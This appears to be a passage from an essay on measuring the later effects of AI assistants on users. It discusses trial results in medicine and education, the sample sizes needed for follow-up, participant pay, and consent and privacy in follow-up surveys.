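Ninety patients, less than 1%, could not be reached: 61 in the AI group and 29 in the other group. Treatment failure was so rare that even these few missing patients could affect the comparison. If treatment had failed for all of them, the failure rates would have been 3.4% in the AI group and 2.6% in the other.

Clinicians and patients can also be right about different things when they rate an assistant. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which covers 866 conversations in Google's health app, both groups preferred a specialized assistant to an ordinary chatbot, but their ratings were not significantly correlated. At least one set of ratings must therefore be a poor guide to how the appointment went, which neither set measured.

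### Test scores

Schools can measure later benefits more easily than most chatbot companies because they already test their students. *One Click Away* (2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned students used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial math sessions. Their math results rose slightly, by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The AI may have contributed little to this gain, since practice on Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains, according to the trial's abstract.

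Students can learn from studying with an AI assistant without realizing it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to an assistant while studying raised scores on a later test but not students' ratings of their own knowledge. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the gain was 0.27 standard deviations among 211 people, and that most of it remained a week later. The review also describes an experiment with the opposite effect on test scores, in which 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower.

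Performance during a session can also be misleading. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) recounts a well-known trial with about 1,000 high-school students, in which those who practiced math with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on an exam without it. The exam came only minutes after the practice, however. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyzed the results to account for the trial having assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and found the evidence of harm too weak to rely on. The gain in practice still didn't carry over to the exam.

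### What routine follow-up would take

Rearranging the formula for ad experiments gives roughly how many answers a company needs from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

n = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

| Difference to detect | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| Working routers, 80% or 50% | About 36 |
| Working routers, 80% or 82% | About 6,200 |
| Well-being, 0.05 standard deviations | 6,400 |
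| Treatment failure, 2.0% or 1.5% | About 11,000 |

The last row matches the Kenyan trial's estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000. That trial had fewer than 4,700 patients per group. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest changes in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital stays, would take more than 100,000 patients. Few researchers can find that many people, though companies with hundreds of millions of users can.

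To get 6,400 answers per group, a company would have to invite about 6,700 people in each if 95% replied, as in the British trial, or 17,300 if 37% did, as in the Character.AI study. Inviting more people would make up for the lost precision but not for any bias in who replied.

High response rates cost money. Luettgau and colleagues raised the pay from £12 an hour in the first session to £18 in the second, and Zhang and colleagues raised theirs from $4 to $10 per survey. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day trial of relationship advice at Google DeepMind that paid $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus and sent three reminders per session. At the typical session lengths reported, that is about $56 for each of the 992 participants, or roughly $55,000 in all. This is a small sum for a large AI company but a large one compared with the cost of the advice. In Kenya,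 the AI cost four cents per patient, so paying each patient even a dollar for a follow-up answer would have cost 25 times as much as the AI.

The company also has to ask permission before the user leaves, and it needs a way to reach them even if they delete the app. People who agree will differ from people who don't, so it should record how many refuse. An email asking whether the breakup advice helped could be read by the user's partner, so the first message should say only that the company has a question about a past conversation. Checking medical or school records would require separate consent. Some people will reply that things have gotten worse, and the company needs to be ready for that. The British researchers gave everyone information about mental health support at the end of each session.

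A follow-up message can also bring people back to the product, so the company should leave those visits out of its retention figures, as with visits prompted by notifications.

By the time a three-week follow-up is finished, the model it studied may already have been replaced. Cursor replaces its model every few hours, and the version of GPT-4o in the British trial was more than a year old when the trial began. Follow-ups are too slow to train each new version, but a company could use them to find out which early measurements are worth training on. In the British trial, that would have meant giving more weight to whether people intended to follow the advice than to how long they talked.
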